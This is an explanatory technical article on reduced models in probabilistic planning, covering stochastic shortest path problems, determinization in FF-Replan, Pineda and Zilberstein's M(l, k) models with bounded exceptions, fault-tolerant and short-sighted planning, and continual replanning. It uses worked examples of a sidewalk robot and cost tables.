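# Reduced models in probabilistic planning: bounded exceptions, per-state simplification and rare harmful outcomes

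## Planning with uncertain outcomes, and the shortcut of ignoring some

Probabilistic planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions whose results are uncertain. A delivery robot that speeds up may skid, and a car on a back road may get a flat tire. A planner takes a description of the world, a starting point and a goal, and computes what the robot, car or other agent should do in the situations that might come up. Doing this exactly takes a great deal of computation because the number of possible situations grows quickly. Researchers therefore often delete some of the possible results, usually the unlikely ones, and solve the smaller problem that remains, called a reduced model. The original, with every result and its true probability, is the full model. Solving the reduced model can save a lot of time, but the deleted results may include the one the agent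 most needed to prepare for.

### The full model

The usual formal setting is the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. It is a type of Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, build an SSP from these parts:

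- a finite set of states S, each describing the whole situation at one moment;
- a finite set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- a cost function C(s, a), the price of taking action a in state s;
- a start state s₀;
- a set of goal states G, where the agent stays forever at no further cost.

An action's outcomes are its possible results, each with its probability. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and solving the SSP means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost. The definition also requires that at least one policy reach a goal with probability 1 from every state.

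Write V(s) for the lowest expected cost of getting from state s to a goal. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

Each action's expected total cost is its immediate cost plus the average cost of continuing from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The planner chooses the action with the lowest total. At a goal, V is zero.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, describe a robot on a sidewalk next to a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. To make this a complete SSP, suppose the robot must travel three blocks to reach a door, the probabilities apply to each block, and a block costs 1 unit at high speed and 2 at low speed. A slide still carries the robot to the end of the block but leaves it in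 the street, and getting back onto the sidewalk costs 20. The blocks and costs are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The SSP has seven states: four on the sidewalk, including the start and the door, and three in the street.

Working backwards from the door gives the best policy. On the last block, going fast has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and going slowly has an expected cost of 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 2.4, so slow is better. The same comparison holds on the two earlier blocks. The best policy is therefore to go slowly all the way, at an expected cost of 7.2, compared with 9 for going fast all the way.

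### Why the full model is slow to solve

A problem with seven states is easy to solve. Value iteration, the classic method, starts with any guess at V, applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state, and repeats until the values settle. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem. If the robot also has a battery with ten charge levels and keeps track of whether each of twenty gates is open, the seven states become about 73 million.

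Heuristic search avoids much of this work when the start state is known. Two widely used heuristic search algorithms, LAO\* and LRTDP, begin with an optimistic estimate of V, one that never exceeds the true cost, and follow whichever actions currently look best from the start. They apply the Bellman equation only to states those actions can reach. As the estimates there rise, other actions may begin to look better, and the search shifts to them, until neither the estimates nor the chosen actions change. The search may never evaluate states that look bad from the outset, and *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kolobov, 2013) illustrates a case where this unvisited region is arbitrarily large. The running time therefore depends heavily on how many states the agent could reach, which deleting outcomes can reduce. If every action has three outcomes, ten steps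 can lead to as many as 59,049 different states, whereas a ten-step plan with one outcome per action passes through only ten states after the start.

### FF-Replan and its critics

Taken to the limit, this gives a determinization, a reduced model in which every action has exactly one outcome. Few people expected much of the idea before the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Most entrants were MDP solvers, but the winner, FF-Replan, removed the probabilities from the problem before it started planning.

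*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) first converts each uncertain action into a certain one. It passes the result to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, which returns a single sequence of actions from start to goal. FF-Replan stores the states along that sequence in a table, each with its action, and the agent follows the table. If an unexpected outcome takes the agent to a state that the table does not cover, FF-Replan replans by running FF again from that state.

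The version that won in 2004 kept only each action's most probable outcome, a method known as most-likely-outcome determinization. *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) places this method at one extreme of a family of models, M(l, k). Here l limits how many outcomes per action are kept without restriction, and k limits how many occurrences of the other outcomes are planned for. The 2004 winner is M(1, 0).

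Yoon and his co-authors later tried an all-outcomes determinization, which turns every outcome into a separate action, as though the agent could choose which outcome occurs. For the robot, "go fast and stay on the sidewalk" and "go fast and slide" become two different moves, and FF can use the first and ignore the second. This version guarantees that any action it selects begins some sequence with a nonzero chance of reaching the goal, though that chance may be tiny. Pineda and Zilberstein (2014), in *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models*, give the example of a simulated race car that sometimes accelerates by accident when the driver holds the speed steady. An all-outcomes planner could choose to hold the speed steady in order to accelerate.

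Yoon and colleagues ran both versions on the 2004 problems, with 30 attempts at each. Their counts of successful attempts show where each version breaks down:

| 2004 problem | Most-likely-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tires, with spares on call | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tires, with spares on one route only | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Air travel with steps that rarely succeed | 0 | 30 | 30 |
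| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The first two rows describe nearly the same problem, in which a car must reach its destination and may get a flat tire on the way. If the driver can always phone for a spare, ignoring flats does no harm. If only one of two routes has spares, a planner that ignores flats has no reason to prefer it, and both versions of FF-Replan failed on most attempts. In the air travel problem, each journey requires a step with a very small chance of success. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so a determinized problem that keeps only that outcome has no solution. The all-outcomes version assumes the step will succeed and retries it until it does. On exploding blocks, the table conflicts with the paper's text, which reports success only for the all-outcomes version.

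FF-Replan's victory depended a good deal on the choice of problems. In the ordinary block-stacking domains, a dropped block lands on the table and the agent picks it up again. Yoon and colleagues themselves attribute the result to competition problems that mostly did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They also tested the all-outcomes version on the 2006 competition, where it beat the official winner overall. They found that some of its success with tires came from instances that needed no careful choice of route, and some from luck.

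Little and Thiebaux (2007) generalized this suspicion in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, arguing that determinization does badly on problems that are "probabilistically interesting". A blog summary of their argument, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), gives the conditions informally. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choice of action, not just luck, must affect which path it ends up on. There must also be a trap that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. This means that at some state on the way to the goal, two actions both leave a chance of success, but one carries a higher risk of the trap.

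In one example, a climber is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works, while climbing down alone works 60% of the time and is fatal the other 40%. Most-likely-outcome determinization ignores the possible fall, so the planner chooses to climb down. All-outcomes determinization makes the same choice if every move has a cost of one, because climbing down is the shorter plan. The planner chooses to call for help if each outcome's cost is the negative logarithm of its probability, because the lowest-cost sequence is then the most probable one. But with these costs, the planner always picks the slow speed for the robot, however little a slide costs, because the robot is always more likely to stay on the sidewalk at low speed.

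The robot example also suggests that Little and Thiebaux's conditions, at least as the blog post presents them, are too narrow. The robot can always get back to the sidewalk, so its problem contains no trap and does not count as interesting under these conditions. Yet both versions of FF-Replan would drive fast and average 9 where 7.2 was possible. The conditions concern the chance of reaching the goal, and a planner can keep that chance at 100% while still choosing a much less efficient plan than it could.

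### Dead ends and the cost of giving up

A trap like the climber's is a dead end, a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal whatever it does. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes this from a state that is a dead end only under a particular policy. For example, a car with a flat tire and a spare in the trunk is stuck under a policy that never fits the spare, but another policy could get it moving.

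Dead ends violate the SSP definition because no policy reaches the goal from them. Their expected cost is infinite, and value iteration does not converge. If every policy might reach a dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs does not help to choose between them.

Kolobov and colleagues deal with this by setting a finite penalty, D. The obvious approach is to charge D whenever the agent enters a dead end, but this has an odd consequence. Take a state with a single action, which leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise, and which costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost of that state works out at D + ε. It is more expensive than the dead end itself, even though the goal is still possible. So they cap the cost of every state instead:

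V(s) = min { D, minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ] }

If continuing would cost D or more, the agent stops and incurs a cost of D instead. This is equivalent to adding a "give up" action with cost D to every state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary SSP that the usual algorithms can solve. Pineda and Zilberstein's 2014 paper does this with D = 500 in a flat-tire problem called triangle-tireworld.

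The choice of D can change which action the planner prefers. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal or a dead end with equal probability, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, and with a smaller D the planner prefers the risky action. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to set D, but they report that a good value is usually easy to guess, and D = 500 gave the highest possible chance of success on all of their test problems.

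A guess at the cap D is more likely to be too low when disasters are rare. Suppose a risky action saves an amount c and adds a probability p of a dead end. If the remaining costs are small, the planner avoids the risk only when p × D is greater than c. For a one-in-a-thousand disaster and a saving of 1 unit, D has to exceed 1,000, so with a cap of 500 the planner would take the risk. If a determinization has deleted the disaster from the model, the planner treats p as zero, and no value of D makes any difference.

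### Choosing badly and arriving unprepared

Leaving out an outcome can do harm in two ways. The planner may pick a dangerous action because its model does not contain the danger, as with the climber who goes down alone and the robot that drives fast when a slide costs 20. Or the omitted outcome may occur and leave the agent in a bad state with no action ready, so it has to stop and plan there.

A bad choice and the lack of a plan for an ignored outcome can each cause harm without the other. Once the climber has fallen, no plan would help, so all the harm came from the choice. If the robot's cost of leaving the street is 5 instead of 20, going fast costs 1.5 per block on average and going slowly costs 2.1. Fast is then the right choice even in the full model, and the determinization also selects it. But a robot that covers three blocks at high speed slides at least once on about 27% of its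 trips, and each time it sits in traffic while the planner computes a way out. The cost of 5 covers getting back onto the sidewalk but not this planning time. A robot with a policy for the full model avoids the delay because it already has an action for the street.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein set out to reduce the harm of an agent reaching a state unprepared. They point out that earlier methods assumed an agent could safely replan anywhere. Besides the robot, they give the example of a self-driving car that misses its turn and has to replan in the middle of an intersection.

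All-outcomes determinization is vulnerable to both harms, even though it keeps every outcome. It treats the slide as a separate move that the robot can choose not to make, so the risk of sliding does not count against driving fast. The finished plan is also a single sequence of actions, with no action for the street. To choose well, a planner needs the bad outcome attached to the action that causes it, with its probability and cost. The agent also needs an action for the state where it lands, however unlikely that state was. Slowing down cuts the share of trips with a slide to about 6%, but on those trips the robot still has no planned action for the street.

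## Building a reduced model from primary outcomes and a bound on exceptions

The M(l, k) models of Pineda and Zilberstein fall between a determinization, which leaves out the robot's slide, and the full model, which includes every possible slide. They keep each bad outcome attached to the action that causes it, with its true probability, but the planner accounts for only a fixed number of bad outcomes in any one run and plans as if no more could happen after that.

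### The construction

The modeler takes the full model's list of outcomes for each action and sorts them into primary and exceptional outcomes. An outcome here is a change to the world, such as "the tire goes flat", so the same outcome leads to different next states depending on the agent's current state. Primary outcomes can happen any number of times in the reduced model. Each occurrence of an exceptional outcome counts as an exception.

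The labels belong to the action, so an outcome that is primary in one state is primary in every state. In their experiments, Pineda and Zilberstein label whole families of actions at once, so a car's "move" has the same primary outcome on every road. The definition does not require a primary outcome to be likely or harmless, so a modeler could make the flat tire primary and the safe arrival exceptional.

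Each state of the reduced model is a pair ⟨s, j⟩, where s is a state of the full model and j counts the exceptions the plan still allows. The counter starts at k, so the start state is ⟨s₀, k⟩. Actions have the same costs as in the full model, and ⟨s, j⟩ is a goal whenever s is a goal, whatever the value of j.

The counter determines which probabilities the planner uses. Let pᵢ be the true probability of outcome i of action a, and let sᵢ be the state that this outcome leads to from s. While j is above zero, every outcome keeps its true probability, and an exception lowers the counter by one:

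- T′(⟨s, j⟩, a, ⟨sᵢ, j⟩) = pᵢ if outcome i is primary;
- T′(⟨s, j⟩, a, ⟨sᵢ, j − 1⟩) = pᵢ if outcome i is exceptional.

When j reaches zero, the exceptions disappear and the primary outcomes share out the whole probability:

- T′(⟨s, 0⟩, a, ⟨sᵢ, 0⟩) = pᵢ / P if outcome i is primary, where P is the total probability of the action's primary outcomes;
- an exceptional outcome has probability 0.

Dividing by P, called rescaling, makes the remaining probabilities sum to one, as they must in any MDP. If an action has only one primary outcome, rescaling makes that outcome certain.

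An M(l, k) reduction is any model built in this way with at most l primary outcomes per action and a counter that starts at k. Different models can share the same l and k, because the modeler also chooses which outcomes are primary. The all-outcomes determinization is not an M(l, k) reduction for any l and k, because it turns each outcome into a separate action, while an M(l, k) reduction keeps an action's outcomes together.

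The exception counter goes up from 0 to k in Pineda and Zilberstein's 2014 version and down from k in the 2019 version. The 2019 pseudocode nevertheless starts the counter at 0, as does the definition in Pineda's dissertation, *Efficient Probabilistic Reasoning Using Partial State-Space Exploration* (2019). This is apparently left over from the earlier convention. Anyone who copies that line into a program that counts down will get a model with no exceptions, however large k is.

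The reduced model is itself an SSP, so LAO\* and LRTDP can solve it without modification. Since the counter never goes up, the pairs form k + 1 layers, and a run never returns to a higher layer. With l = 1, every action in the bottom layer is deterministic. Pineda and Zilberstein use this in FF-LAO\*, which passes every state in the bottom layer to FF, the planner inside FF-Replan, and handles probabilities only in the layers above. Because FF does not always find an optimal sequence, FF-LAO\* may miss the best plan even for the reduced model.

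### Why a larger state space can take less time to solve

Adding a counter enlarges the state space, so a problem with a million states has four million state-counter pairs when k = 3. But the bound on exceptions can greatly shrink the part that heuristic search has to cover.

Take a plan with a fixed action at each of 20 steps, and suppose that every action has one primary and one exceptional outcome. The full model contains 2²⁰ different sequences of outcomes. A reduced model contains only those with at most k exceptions, and their number is the sum of the ways to choose which steps go wrong:

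C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, k)

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to pick i steps out of 20. The table gives this count, together with the share of actual runs that these sequences account for if each step independently has a 10% or a 2% chance of an exception.

| k | Outcome sequences | Share of runs, 10% exceptions | Share of runs, 2% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12% | 67% |
| 1 | 21 | 39% | 94% |
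| 2 | 211 | 68% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 1,351 | 87% | 99.9% |
| No limit | 1,048,576 | 100% | 100% |

With k = 3, the planner considers about one in 776 sequences, and these have a combined probability of 87% even when each step has a 10% chance of an exception. The method depends on a small share of sequences holding most of the probability. If exceptions are common or the plan is long, a small k covers little of it. At 10% per step, a 100-step plan stays within three exceptions less than 1% of the time.

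Increasing l, the number of primary outcomes per action, adds many more outcome sequences than increasing k, the bound on exceptions. Suppose each action has three outcomes and the horizon is 20 steps. With one primary outcome and k = 3, there are 9,921 sequences. With two primary outcomes and k = 0, there are 1,048,576, because either primary outcome can occur at every step.

These figures are upper limits on the planner's work, since different sequences often lead to the same state. A car that slips on the third step and a car that slips on the fourth may end up in the same place at the same speed. The full model is then smaller than the count suggests, and the reduced model saves less or can even be larger than the full one. For example, the three-block sidewalk trip has seven states. An M(1, 0) model that ignores slides reaches only four of them, but with k = 1 the planner can reach ten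 pairs, because it needs separate copies of most sidewalk positions for before and after a slide. Pineda and Zilberstein claim a benefit only for well-chosen primary outcomes and values of k. In their 2014 experiments with a simulated race car, the number of reachable states fell by orders of magnitude.

### A robot that comes to harm only after two exceptions

On the three-block trip, a single slide causes all the damage, so allowing for one exception is enough to get the choice right. With staying on the sidewalk as the primary outcome and k = 1, the planner chooses to go slowly from the start and computes an expected cost of 7.12, close to the true 7.2. Its plan after a slide is less sensible. The counter is then at zero, so the model contains no more slides and the planner chooses to go fast for the rest of the trip.

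A second robot problem shows what happens when the harm lies further away. It keeps Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's slip probabilities, but all its costs are invented. A slip now takes the robot only to the edge of the sidewalk, and it has to slip again to end up in the street. The problem has four states (start, edge, street and goal) and these actions:

- FAST, from the start, costs 1. It reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and slips to the edge with probability 0.1.
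- SLOW, from the start, costs 3. It reaches the goal with probability 0.98 and slips to the edge with probability 0.02.
- RETURN, from the edge, costs 1. It reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and falls into the street with probability 0.1.
- Recovery, from the street, costs 1,000 and always reaches the goal.

The primary outcomes are not slipping and not falling, so l = 1. The planner starts at k = 0, where no exceptions are allowed and each speed costs only its action cost. When k = 1, a slip uses up the only exception, so the planner treats RETURN as certain to work and assigns the edge an expected cost of 1. FAST then costs 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. When k = 2, one exception remains after a slip, so RETURN costs 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101, and FAST costs 1 + 0.1 × 101 = 11.1.

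| k | Estimate for FAST | Estimate for SLOW | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | FAST |
| 1 | 1.1 | 3.02 | FAST |
| 2 | 11.1 | 5.02 | SLOW |

No run can contain more than two exceptions, so the estimates for k = 2 or more are the true expected costs. With k = 0 or 1, the planner picks an action that costs more than twice as much as the alternative.

The jump between k = 1 and k = 2 looks odd next to the previous table, where each extra exception added a modest share of the runs. For FAST, the k = 1 model covers 99% of runs, but the remaining 1% accounts for 10 of the 11.1 units of expected cost. The share of runs a model covers is therefore a poor guide to whether its plan is safe. Safety depends on whether k is at least as large as the number of exceptions needed to reach the harm.

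The planner also gives no warning that its k is too small. With k = 1, the street never appears in the model, so the estimates for FAST and SLOW stay at 1.1 and 3.02 however much recovery costs. SLOW is in fact the better choice whenever recovery costs more than 240.

Harmless exceptions make the problem worse, because they use up the same counter. Suppose the robot first has to open a gate that occasionally sticks for a moment, and the modeler labels the sticking as exceptional because it is the less likely outcome. With k = 2, the robot goes slowly, as it should, if the gate opens smoothly. If the gate sticks, the counter is down to 1 when the robot reaches the sidewalk, and the plan is to go fast even though the street is just as dangerous. Setting k = 3 fixes this, but a second gate would require k = 4. How much this matters in practice depends on when the agent replans and resets the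 counter.

### What rescaling does to a small chance of harm

If the harmful outcome is exceptional, rescaling sets its probability to zero when the counter is zero, whatever the original value. A 10% slip and a 2% slip are then both impossible in the reduced model, so FAST and SLOW differ only in action cost.

Dividing by P is only one way to redistribute the probability. The general definition allows any positive probabilities for the primary outcomes, as long as they sum to one. Pineda and Zilberstein suggest that it might be better to give an exception's probability to the primary outcomes that most resemble it, such as those that lead to similar states or states of similar value. This could help if one of the primary outcomes is also bad, but it would not help the robot, whose only primary outcome at either speed is to arrive safely.

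Making the harm primary keeps it in the model, but with one primary outcome per action, rescaling turns a 2% slip into a certainty. In the robot's case, this usually doesn't produce a cautious plan. FAST, SLOW and RETURN have two outcomes each, so there are eight possible M(1, 0) models. If every action goes wrong for certain, FAST costs 1,002 and SLOW costs 1,004, so the planner still chooses FAST. Only one of the eight models leads to SLOW, the one in which FAST always slips, SLOW never does and RETURN always fails. That model would favor SLOW even if SLOW were actually more likely to slip than FAST, because it doesn't use the true probabilities.

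With more than one primary outcome the distortion is milder, but it can still change how two actions compare. Suppose an action reaches the goal with probability 0.6, makes no progress with probability 0.3 and slides with probability 0.1. If the modeler keeps only the goal and the slide, rescaling raises the chance of a slide to 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. For a second action with probabilities 0.38, 0.6 and 0.02 for the same outcomes, the chance of a slide becomes 0.02 / 0.4, or 5%. The first action is five times as likely to cause a slide as the second, but in the reduced model it is less than three times as likely, because rescaling inflates the remaining probabilities more when the modeler drops more probability from an action.

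Rescaling can also remove the chance of success. In the air travel problem from the 2008 planning competition, one kind of step succeeds with probability 1/25. If failure is the primary outcome and success the exception, a planner with one exception left handles the step correctly, because failures do not lower the counter and the expected number of attempts is still 25. After the success, the counter is at zero and the next step of this kind can never succeed. A journey with five such steps needs k to be at least 5. With a smaller k, the goal is unreachable in the reduced model. Pineda and Zilberstein point out that a reduction can create dead ends like this in a problem that had none.

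### Fault-tolerant planning

Researchers were planning for a bounded number of failures before the M(l, k) models appeared. In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) assumed that an action has a set of possible results and that the planner does not know how likely each one is. In this setting, a strong plan reaches the goal whatever happens, while a weak plan reaches it if things go well. Often no strong plan exists, because it would have to survive every combination of errors. Jensen and colleagues gave each action one primary effect and a set of failures, and looked for plans that reach the goal in every run with at most n failures. Their example is a twin-engined aircraft, which can recover from the loss of one engine but perhaps not of both.

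They also add a counter to the state. For n = 1, their algorithm 1-FTP builds two plans backwards from the goal: a main plan for use before any failure and a recovery plan for use afterwards. It adds an action to the main plan only when the recovery plan already covers every state that a failure of that action could lead to. The agent therefore has a recovery plan before it needs one, unlike the robot in the street, which planned with a determinized model.

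*Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) shows how the plan changes as the bound goes up. In its example, a robot has to cross a small road network where some roads can give it a flat tire and spare tires are available at two places. If the plan allows for no faults, the robot drives straight to its destination. If the plan allows for one, the robot picks up the spare on its route. If the plan allows for two, the robot makes a detour for the other spare and collects both before it tries any risky road.

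Domshlak also lets each outcome count as any whole number of faults, so a modeler could make a serious failure use up more of the allowance than a trivial one. The M(l, k) counter adds one for every exception. He shows that with a fixed bound on faults and exactly one primary outcome per action, deciding whether a plan exists is no harder in the worst case than planning without uncertainty. With two primary outcomes, it is as hard as finding a plan that works whatever happens. These results apply to planning without probabilities, but they are consistent with the sequence counts, where a second primary outcome added far more sequences than a few exceptions did.

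Fault-tolerant plans guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, regardless of cost or likelihood. By this criterion, FAST and SLOW are equally good for the robot near the street. Either can lead to a slip and then a fall, and in both cases the longest run takes three steps and ends at the goal. If the street were a dead end, no plan could tolerate two faults and the method would return nothing. An M(1, 2) planner that assigned the dead end a cost of 1,000 would still choose SLOW.

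Pineda, Lu and colleagues (2013) reintroduced probabilities in *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty*, specifying how likely each fault is. They found that including faults made LAO\* much slower because the number of reachable states grew dramatically, so they planned for a bounded number of faults. The M(l, k) models, published a year later, also allow several primary outcomes per action.

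### Cutting by distance instead

Trevizan and Veloso (2012), in *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, instead make the problem smaller by planning only a fixed number of actions ahead. Their planner, SSiPP, keeps every outcome at its true probability. It treats the states at that limit as artificial goals, each with an estimate of the remaining cost, and plans again when the agent reaches one.

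With a range of one action, the robot's planner includes the edge of the sidewalk but not what could happen next. If its estimate for the edge is 1, it computes 1.1 for FAST and 3.02 for SLOW, as the M(1, 1) model does. With a range of two, it also includes the street as an artificial goal, and it goes slowly if its estimate for the street is close to 1,000 but fast if the estimate is an optimistic 1. With a range of three, it covers the full problem.

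A short-sighted planner can account for a harm beyond its range if its estimate of what lies there is good enough. An M(l, k) planner has no estimate to stand in for the exceptions it drops, but it follows the primary outcomes all the way to the goal. If the robot's route ends at a locked door 30 steps away, even the M(1, 0) model includes the door, but a planner that looks three steps ahead will miss it unless its estimates happen to reflect it.

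A variant in *Trajectory-Based Short-Sighted Probabilistic Planning* treats states the agent is unlikely to reach as artificial goals. This is closer to a bound on exceptions because it also removes rare events, but the planner still attaches a cost to what it removes. Trevizan and Veloso later combined SSiPP with determinization. According to *Depth-based short-sighted stochastic shortest path problems* (2014), the combination found acceptable plans faster than SSiPP alone on problems without dead ends and did about as well on problems with them. *Fast SSP Solvers Using Short-Sighted Labeling* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2017) does not remove states. Its algorithm, FLARES, looks a short distance ahead only to decide whether it has finished with a state, and its search can go as far as it needs to.

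## Replanning after too many exceptions, and how much to keep in the model

A plan that allows for k exceptions no longer applies after one more occurs. FF-Replan stopped the agent at that point and planned again from its current state. If k is at least one, the agent can start replanning before the plan fails. When its counter of remaining exceptions reaches zero, it still has an action for its current state, and it can compute the next plan while carrying out that action.

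### Planning during the last covered action

Pineda and Zilberstein turn this idea into an algorithm for continual planning, in which planning and acting overlap. The steps are:

1. Build the reduced model from the start state, with the counter at k, and solve it before moving.
2. Follow the plan as long as the counter is above zero. Each exception lowers the counter by one.
3. When the counter reaches zero in some state s, look up the plan's action for ⟨s, 0⟩ and list every state that this action could lead to in the full model, including the states that only an exception would produce.
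4. Build a new reduced model with an artificial start state. This state has a single action, which costs nothing and leads to each of the listed states with its true probability, with the counter back at k.
5. Carry out the old plan's action, and solve the new model at the same time.
6. When the action ends, switch to the new plan and return to step 2.

The planner needs the artificial start state because it begins planning before the action has ended, when the agent does not yet know which state it will end up in. The new plan therefore has to cover every state the action could lead to.

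With k = 1, the robot that can slip to the edge of the sidewalk and from there into the street first plans to go FAST. The model behind this plan leaves out the street, so the plan has an action for the edge but none for the street. If the robot slips, it is at the edge with its counter at zero, and its action under the old plan is RETURN. This action leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the street with probability 0.1, so the artificial start state has the same two outcomes with the same probabilities. The planner works out what to do in the street while the robot is on its way back, so the robot already has the recovery action if it falls.

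This works only if the planner finishes before RETURN does. Pineda and Zilberstein assume that one action always lasts long enough to solve the new model, which keeps the algorithm and its analysis simple. If planning takes longer, the robot has to wait where the action left it, which may be in the street.

When k = 0, the counter is at zero from the start, so the published algorithm, taken literally, would replan during every action and always have a plan for the next state, even after an exception. But in their 2014 paper on reduced models, Pineda and Zilberstein describe planners with k = 0 that had no action ready after an exception, so the simulated race car had to stop while it computed a new plan.

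The action the agent takes while replanning is also a weak point. The old plan chose it for a state with the counter at zero, where the planner assumed nothing more could go wrong. The agent therefore acts optimistically just after something has gone wrong, which may be a bad time to do so. Suppose the robot is about to start its three-block trip with k = 1, and a sticking wheel has just used up the one exception. It drives the first block fast while it replans, then drives the other two slowly. The expected cost is 3 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 7.8, compared with 7.2 for driving slowly all the way.

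With a larger k, waiting until the counter reaches zero to replan can make the robot behave more safely after two harmless exceptions than after one. Suppose k = 2 in the sticking gate example. If the gate sticks once, the counter is at 1 when the robot reaches the sidewalk, so the robot keeps its old plan and goes FAST. If the gate sticks twice, the counter reaches zero, so the planner replans with two exceptions allowed again, and the robot goes slowly.

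### Planning under a time limit

The anytime version of the algorithm no longer assumes that planning can finish during one action. An anytime planner can supply an action whenever the agent needs one, and its choices improve with more time. Pineda and Zilberstein's version plans during every action, whatever the value of the exception counter. When the action ends, the planner stops, even if it hasn't finished, and the agent takes the action that currently has the lowest estimated cost. The agent always uses the estimates for ⟨s, k⟩, as if no exception had happened yet. A robot with k = 2 therefore goes slowly after the gate has stuck once, provided the planner has had enough time to make its estimates accurate.

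The procedure that Pineda and Zilberstein use with FF-LAO\*, their solver that hands the deterministic part of the problem to FF, also acts only on plans for ⟨s, k⟩. It does not plan during execution, so if the agent reaches a state with no such plan, it waits while FF-LAO\* computes one. After a first exception, the existing plan already contains an action for the new state with the counter at k − 1, but the procedure looks only for one with the counter at k. The agent therefore has to stop unless the same state also lies on a route without exceptions. The bound k improves the agent's choice of action before an exception but doesn't prevent it from stopping afterwards.

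The simplest way to plan during execution is to let a heuristic search keep working from the original start state while the agent carries out whatever action currently looks best. *Realtime Concurrent Planning and Plan Execution in Stochastic Domains* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) shows that such an agent may never reach the goal. Early in the search, the best-looking plan may send the agent to a state that later versions of the plan avoid. The search then ignores the state the agent is in, because that state is no longer on any route worth considering from the start.

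Pineda and Zilberstein's remedy is to search from the agent's current position. The planner assigns one action to each state, so if the robot has already begun to drive fast from some corner, a search from that corner could make driving fast the permanent choice there. They therefore search from a copy of the current state, in which the only useful action is the one already under way. The original state stays in the model with all its actions, so the planner can choose differently if the agent comes back. They prove that an agent using this method always reaches the goal in problems without dead ends, as long as the search starts from an optimistic estimate of the costs. The artificial start state in the M(l, k) algorithm serves the same purpose as the copy.

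Another way to gain time is to start replanning earlier. In their paper on reduced models, Pineda and Zilberstein suggest replanning at the first exception instead of the k-th, or even planning for the most likely exceptions before any occur.

Starting to replan early could reduce the chance that the agent is left without an action. As a rough example, suppose each action has a 5% chance of an exception and planning takes as long as five actions, during which the agent follows its old plan. If the agent waits until its counter is at zero to replan, any exception in those five steps leaves it without an action, and the chance of that is 23%. If it has k = 3 and starts replanning after the first exception, its old plan can still handle two more. Only a third exception within the five steps would leave it without an action, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. The planner would also have to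 redo some of its work if an exception changed the agent's route.

### The exact expected cost of replanning

The expected cost that a planner computes for its own plan is correct only if the reduced model is. To compare reduced models, researchers need the cost that the agent would actually incur, with exceptions occurring at their true rate and all the resulting replanning included. Most systems that mix planning and acting use rules of thumb to decide when to replan, so researchers have to estimate this cost by simulation. The M(l, k) algorithm replans at fixed points, so Pineda and Zilberstein can compute the cost exactly.

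They start from a plan π for every state-counter pair in the reduced model, including pairs the agent is unlikely to reach. At every point, the continual planner takes the action that π prescribes for the current pair. Once the actions are fixed, no decisions remain, and the agent's behavior is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from state to state with known probabilities. The chain starts at ⟨s₀, k⟩ and follows two rules:

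- if j is above zero, the agent takes the action π(⟨s, j⟩), every outcome has its true probability, and an exception lowers j by one;
- if j is zero, the agent takes the action π(⟨s, 0⟩), every outcome again has its true probability, and the counter goes to k whatever happens.

The second rule differs from the reduced model, in which no exception can occur when j is zero. The chain takes its actions from the reduced model and its probabilities from the full one. Its expected cost, written V_cp with "cp" for continual planning, satisfies

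V_cp(⟨s, j⟩) = C(s, a) + Σ Pr(⟨s′, j′⟩ | ⟨s, j⟩) · V_cp(⟨s′, j′⟩), where a = π(⟨s, j⟩),

and is zero at a goal. This is the Bellman equation without the minimum, because π has already made the choices.

For the robot with k = 1, the chain begins with FAST, and a slip takes the robot to the edge with the counter at zero. The reduced model leaves out a fall from there, but the chain includes it, so the exact expected cost is 11.1, not the 1.1 that the planner computed. The exact cost is also 11.1 with k = 0, because the robot again goes FAST and every later state has only one action. With k = 2 the robot goes SLOW, and the exact cost is 5.02.

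| k | First action | Planner's own estimate | Exact expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | FAST | 1 | 11.1 |
| 1 | FAST | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 2 | SLOW | 5.02 | 5.02 |

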